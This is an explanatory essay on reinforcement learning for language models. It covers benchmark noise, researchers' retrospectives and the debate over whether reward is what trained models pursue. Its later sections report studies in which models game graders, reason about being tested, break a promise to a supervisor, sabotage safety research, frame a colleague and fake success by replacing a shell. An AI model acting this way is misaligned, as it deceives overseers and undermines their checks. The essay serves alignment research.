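Many reported improvements are too small for the experiments behind them to reliably distinguish from chance. Part of the uncertainty comes from the size of the test. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine trained models 20 times each and found that randomness in generating answers could, by itself, change a model's score by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on the 40-question AMC 2023.

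If a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 30 questions correctly, the standard deviation of its score is about 8 percentage points. Averaging 16 attempts at every question reduces this to about 2 points, but it doesn't remove the noise from training, because two runs with the same algorithm produce different models.

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) is a good example because it reports all its runs. It introduces Cue-GRPO, which gives more credit to unusual correct solutions, and compares it with GRPO on AIME problems. The figures are percentages.

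| Training seed | GRPO, pass@1 | Cue-GRPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@256 | Cue-GRPO, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (main experiment) | 7.6 | 8.6 | 47.8 | 52.2 |
| 7 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| 123 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 44.4 | 46.7 |

The new method improved single-attempt scores by a point in the main experiment but made them slightly worse on the other two seeds. Its lead at 256 attempts is more believable because it appears on all three seeds, although plain GRPO's own scores vary by about as much as the largest gain.

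The number of runs needed rises quickly as the gain gets smaller. A standard approximation is

n ≈ 16 · (s / d)²

where n is the number of runs for each method, s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the true gain. This many runs gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% threshold. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 100. *What Broke & Why* gives almost the same numbers for the spread of its own runs. Papers on language models often rely on a single run of each method.

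Broader tests make small gains much easier to establish. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) changed the training algorithm of a 9-billion-parameter model and averaged its accuracy over 14 benchmarks. On that average, runs of the same method differed by only about 0.3 points, while the new algorithm beat DAPO by 3.2, 3.7 and 2.5 points on three seeds (p = 0.012). This is decent evidence that an algorithm can matter, at least on the tasks it was designed for.

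Too few runs can obscure a real improvement as well as suggest a false one. In Shan and colleagues' main comparison, VC-PPO led GRPO by 0.2 points. Over three runs each, the lead grew to 0.9 points, and VC-PPO's worst run was better than GRPO's best.

Repeating runs with different seeds doesn't help if the model itself is unusual. Cue-GRPO's three seeds all used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that improved sharply even with random rewards. Several other comparisons, including Shan and colleagues' and *Tricks or Traps?*, also used only Qwen models. Even if the gains from random rewards came from the model's existing skill at the task, as *Mirage or Method?* suggests, a result on one model family needs checking on another before it can support much of a conclusion about the algorithm.

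This evidence favours the view that the choice of algorithm matters little, but it covers a narrow range of algorithms. Yang and colleagues found that research is concentrated on methods that have no critic and wait for the final result, and that papers usually change a single component, which makes it hard to tell whether two methods differ in substance. Other branches of deep RL, such as methods that learn the value of each action and use those values to choose, remain largely untried at this scale. Even if dozens of close relatives of GRPO perform alike, we can't infer much from that about the untried methods.

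### Looking back from the other side

Several researchers who worked on both deep reinforcement learning (RL) and language models have since said what they think deep RL got wrong. Shunyu Yao's essay *The Second Half* (2025) divides RL into the algorithm, the environment and the priors, meaning what an agent knows before training begins. He writes that researchers spent most of their effort on the algorithm, but the priors turned out to matter most, and they came from language pretraining rather than from RL. Llama 4 Scout's head start in Khatri and colleagues' study fits this account.

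This account also vindicates Yao's own research, so he was not a neutral judge of the field's direction, although he was right about it. In the slides *Language Agents*, he had contrasted agents that need millions of training iterations, supervised by RL experts, with language agents that reason about what to do.

Ashvin Nair earned a robotics doctorate at Berkeley, worked on OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, and now leads machine learning at Cursor, which makes a programming tool. According to the notes for his late 2025 interview on the podcast Latent Space, he thinks most deep RL research from 2017 to 2022 came to little because researchers overfitted to benchmarks, tuned too many hidden settings, and rewarded complicated ideas over simple ones that generalize. Henderson's and Engstrom's papers support the first two complaints, and all three are familiar from papers comparing GRPO variants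 on AIME.

Nair emphasizes the tasks more than Yao does. He argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generalize beyond what it trains on, so developers have to bring useful work into training by designing the product and the model together. Cursor's business depends on this approach.

Finbarr Timbers, who spent five years working on games with hidden information at DeepMind, discussed the same history with Nathan Lambert on Lambert's site Interconnects around December 2024. Timbers calls RLHF "RL inspired fine tuning". He thinks that PPO is better than DPO but not particularly important, and that developers could have built ChatGPT with either. However, he doesn't see how OpenAI could have built o1 without reinforcement learning. He considers the reward the main bottleneck, because learned reward models are fragile.

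Ahmadian and colleagues think a strong pretrained policy makes PPO's limit on updates unnecessary. Timbers thinks the limit is most useful when the policy is already good, because a bad update could damage it, and less useful in AlphaZero-style self-play. Lambert replied that REINFORCE might do just as well with enough tuning. The later experiments on long answers support Timbers's view that some limit is needed, but they don't support PPO's version of it.

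Lambert estimated that a reinforcement learning loss improves on DPO by a few percent at most. This agrees with Ivison and colleagues' results, but he co-authored that paper, so the two are hardly independent. He says he backed RLHF in 2023, when others doubted it, without knowing whether it would work, because it was "the only thing I could do as an RL person". He also recalls that his team came to train its Tülu 3 model on verifiable rewards after John Schulman advised them to just do RL on the outputs, and the scores went up. Schulman's advice concerned what to reward and involved no new algorithm.

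Yao emphasizes prior knowledge, Nair the tasks, and Timbers the reward, and each of these is close to the person's own work. They agree that the exact algorithm matters less. But all of them moved to language models and did well there, and researchers who didn't move would probably tell the story differently. Legged robots count against the claim that deep RL came to little. Lambert points out in the same interview that researchers have been training them in simulation and transferring the results to real machines since 2019, and that some robotics companies now rely heavily on the method.

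## Did the vocabulary of rewards and agents mislead thinking about safety?

Deep RL researchers call the score used in training a "reward" and the program being trained an "agent". In everyday English, an agent has aims and a reward is something it wants, so the terms suggest that training produces a system that wants a high score. If such a system were capable enough, it might take control of whatever computes its score, a failure known as wireheading. This worry is separate from the engineering questions, because renaming the reward a "weight" would not change how PPO works.

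In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that reward is not the optimization target of a trained agent. He had written his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning theory and had once believed the opposite.

### Turner's argument

The argument starts from the policy gradient formula, in which the reward only multiplies the update. A high reward strengthens whatever computation led to the action. The update does not require the model to represent the reward, let alone pursue it.

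Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations active in the robot's network at that moment, which are about trash, bins and its own gripper. Later the robot may work out what the button does and could then press it itself, but training has never strengthened a plan to do so. If the robot now aims to put trash away, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead.

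One objection is that training selects for policies with high reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly want other things. If a robot earns reward exactly when trash reaches the bin, selecting for reward also selects for putting trash in the bin. Another objection relies on theorems showing that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward. The conditions for those theorems don't hold in practice, because no real learner tries everything. For example, someone who never tries cocaine doesn't become addicted to it, however rewarding it would have been.

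Turner concluded that trained agents will not mainly value their reward signal, and that developers should treat reward as a tool for shaping a model rather than a statement of what is good. On this view, it is a mistake to look for a reward function that a powerful system could safely maximize. He limited the argument to policy gradient methods and said he had not analysed what happens when the learner is a pretrained language model.

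In 2024 he extended the criticism to well-known arguments about AI risk, including Nick Bostrom's in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Researchers chose the word "reward" decades before large language models existed, so the word isn't evidence of how training affects these models. He worried that people would distrust reinforcement learning because of its terminology, when RLHF was one of the best alignment tools available.

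### When training favours thinking about the grader

Critics reply that training can select for models that seek reward. To see when this would happen, suppose a model sometimes solves a programming problem by reasoning about the task, and sometimes by reasoning about what the grader (the program or model that scores it) will check. If each approach has an adjustable score, as the two answers did in the Canberra example, the average push on an approach is its probability times the difference between its average reward and the overall average reward.

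| Attempts that reason about the grader | Success when reasoning about the task | Success when reasoning about the grader | Average push on reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 90% | 0 |
| 5% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 5% | 60% | 90% | +0.014 |

The first row describes the trash robot, which has no concept of reward when training begins. The second describes a grader that nobody can outguess. In the third, thinking about the grader earns more reward, so training makes it more common. The formula therefore strengthens reward-seeking that already occurs and earns more than the alternatives, but it creates no general pressure to seek reward.

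A pretrained model has read about graders, unit tests and rewards, so it does not start in the first row. Turner later acknowledged overlooking this, and he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a model that reliably abandons the task to pursue reward and tampers with the reward signal to get it.

The older picture of AI as a reward maximizer fits planning better than it fits policy gradients. AlphaZero searches through future moves using a learned estimate of who is winning, and the more it searches, the more its choice depends on how the games would actually end. Go programs that searched this way gave up territory when they were ahead, because they were rewarded for winning, not for the margin. To Turner's critics, this is what optimizing a reward means. Turner answers that the choice depends mostly on the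 learned estimate, which past rewards merely shaped. Much of this dispute is about words, but the example matters for judging earlier thinking about safety. The most famous systems of the 2010s, including DeepMind's Atari and Go programs, chose actions by their estimated value, so people who imagined future AI as a reward maximizer were extrapolating from the best systems they had.

Not every concern about safety depended on the word "reward". In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues warned that the objective a model ends up with could differ from the one used to train it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right of the level instead, following neither the reward nor the coin. Turner's account makes such failures easier to understand but no less worrying.

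### Do trained models track what their graders reward?

By 2026 researchers could test the question on a production model. In March, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, writing for OpenAI, studied a part of o3's reinforcement learning that targeted only capabilities and came before any safety training. They looked for "metagaming", their term for reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario given to the model. Metagaming became more common during this training in tests of both alignment and capability. On the alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of training included no alignment tasks.

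Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming, which rose steadily in a test about falsifying logs while the reasoning stayed about the same length. Frequent cheating doesn't explain it either, because successful reward hacking remained very rare during this part of training. Thinking about the grader may have raised reward in more ordinary ways, since guessing what a hidden test covers also helps an honest programmer. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the published transcripts show what OpenAI says they do.

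A model's written reasoning is uncertain evidence of why it acts, so Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed a model's beliefs and measured its behaviour. They fine-tuned copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards one kind of behaviour and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. In another copy's documents, the two preferences are swapped. If the copies behave differently, that shows whether the model follows the grader or the leadership.

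The team used such an elaborate method for two reasons. A capable model may treat a preference stated in its prompt as a test, as GPT-5.5 did in one transcript. When the documents described only one party's wishes, models also tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same.

In one experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its programming task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

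| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The result counts against Turner's original prediction. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader wanted honesty, it usually left the task unfinished, against its developer's supposed wishes. That behavior comes close to meeting Turner's own definition of a reward optimizer. The documents may have contributed by making honesty more prominent in general, since neither version raised the rate of broken promises above its original level. But that cannot explain why swapping the grader and the developer mattered so much more late in training.

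The same trend appeared with trivial preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 programming tests and four checkpoints, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference over those of users, leadership or an invented EU law. Its behaviour changed comparatively little over training when the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties.

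The evidence is limited to one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and to checkpoints without the safety training that the released o3 received. Turner's prediction requires tampering with the score, which is different from trying to satisfy the grader. An earlier Anthropic experiment was designed to lead a model from mild gaming to rewriting its own reward function, but the model rewrote it in well under 1% of trials.

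It is also unclear whether such a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes long chains of reasoning about what a test's designers would want the model to think, and these chains can be interpreted in almost any way. Højmark and colleagues' measure covers both possibilities.

### What else does a model learn when it learns to cheat?

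In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learns to game its tests can also become worse in other ways. They gave models information about possible cheats, then trained them on programming tasks where those cheats worked. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call this spread from a narrow behaviour to broad misconduct emergent misalignment.

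Jose and Stastny, both associated with Redwood Research, reproduced the effect in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that a model could pass only by cheating, and hinted at the cheats in the prompt. By the end, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. These models also did worse on tests of misconduct, including one in which the model could gain more influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules.

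Adding a few words to the training prompt largely prevented this. When the prompt described cheating as aligned behaviour in this case, the model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that never learned to cheat. The method, called inoculation prompting, also works in supervised learning. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) asked for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts. In four settings, models learned less of that behaviour, with little loss of useful skills.

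This result favours Turner's account of what reward does. Both groups of models earned reward by passing the same faulty tests, and both ended up cheating almost every time. If training simply gave a model the goal of scoring highly, the explanation in the prompt should have made little difference. The explanation's effect makes sense if training strengthens whatever computations were active when the model cheated, since breaking a rule and following an instruction involve different computations. But the experiment also supports worries about reinforcement learning, because a faulty reward produced broad misconduct when the prompt did not include the explanation.

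The framing has to be present during training, at least at the scale Jose and Stastny tried. They also fine-tuned the model beforehand on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as acceptable and useful. The model came to endorse this view, even in debate, but after learning to cheat it was more misaligned than models that learned to cheat without the documents. Its four runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on the team's measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. Inoculation may also leave hidden problems. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that some inoculated models still misbehave under particular system prompts.

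Other attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result found less misalignment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, used open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. Most of the models learned to cheat, but their misalignment was inconsistent. One small Olmo model framed the colleague in 65% of trials, but its average across all the tests was only 12.8%. In a second run with only the random seed changed, the same model framed the colleague in 39% of trials. According to Jose and Stastny, the team also saw no measurable benefit from inoculation.

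Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no wider misalignment in models that learned to cheat. They trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on many kinds of programming task that allowed cheating, without telling the models about any cheats. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and once replaced the computer's command shell with a dummy program that always reported success. Yet both models scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests of misalignment, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke misalignment by telling GPT-OSS in the strongest terms never to cheat while continuing to reward it for cheating. It obeyed briefly, then went back to cheating, and its other behaviour hardly changed.

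Unlike the other studies, those that found more misalignment all gave the models information about the cheats, through prompts or documents. This may have led the models to treat "reward hacker" as a recognizable character with other bad traits. But the models, tasks and training methods also differed, so this is only a plausible guess.

Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that their models learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive for reward. This seems to conflict with the results of Højmark and colleagues, who tested reward-hacking models that Redwood had trained from the same two base models. On short programming tasks, changing the grader's supposed preferences shifted the original GPT-OSS model's coding style by 33 percentage points on average, and the reward-hacking version's by 86. For Kimi, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. Both findings can hold if the models respond strongly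 to a reward they know about but make little effort to discover one. In one of Yudelson and Ivanov's mazes, the model rarely looked for the file containing the reward function, but exploited it the few times it found it.

A model can also learn to break rules without any sign that it is seeking the reward. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow a short constitution that forbids causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps of reward training, the model gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests if it had first been trained on the constitution, and to 82% if it had not. After 120 steps the rates were about equal.

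The constitution had a clearer effect on the excuses. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models reasoned that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model. Turner's account fits this case well, since training strengthens an excuse that leads to a rewarded answer, as it does any other reasoning. A safety researcher who watched only for models that talk about reward would miss these excuses.

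In a second experiment, rewards for cheating on programming tasks raised the original model's cheating rate on a held-out set from 3% to 38%. Character training again did not stop the models from learning to cheat, though they still cheated less on simple written tasks.

### Did the words change what anyone did?

The evidence is thin and consists mostly of people's recollections in online debates. In the 2010s many safety researchers studied idealized agents that maximize a reward perfectly, and Turner's criticism implies that some of this effort went to the wrong problem. But researchers who remember the period say people studied such agents because they are easier to analyse and because very capable systems might come to resemble them. By 2016 or 2017, people who taught deep RL were describing the policy gradient as a way of weighting past behaviour, so where people made the mistake, it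 was not because they didn't know the formula.

A direct effect on training is even harder to find. The first RLHF teams added a KL penalty because they worried that the policy would exploit errors in the reward model. That worry is correct whether or not the policy wants anything. Turner's concern that the terminology would turn policymakers against reinforcement learning was reasonable. He objected when Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer with influence on policy, presented reward maximization as the expected result of training. But it is hard to identify a law or a laboratory's decision that different terminology would have changed.

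Inoculation prompting is a better candidate for a change in practice. Jose and Stastny report that Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, explicitly includes the technique. A developer who thinks of reward as shaping a model has an obvious reason to care what the prompt says about a rewarded action. But the case for the technique rests on experiments, so a developer could adopt it without accepting Turner's argument.

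The vocabulary may also affect the models, which learn from text that describes AI systems as craving reward. Turner now gives this as one reason to expect models to seek reward. Jose and Stastny tested a similar mechanism by fine-tuning Llama on about 19,000 invented documents that said reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences. Training on either the documents or the faulty tests alone had little effect, but after training on both, the model appealed to consequences far more often when it answered ethical questions.
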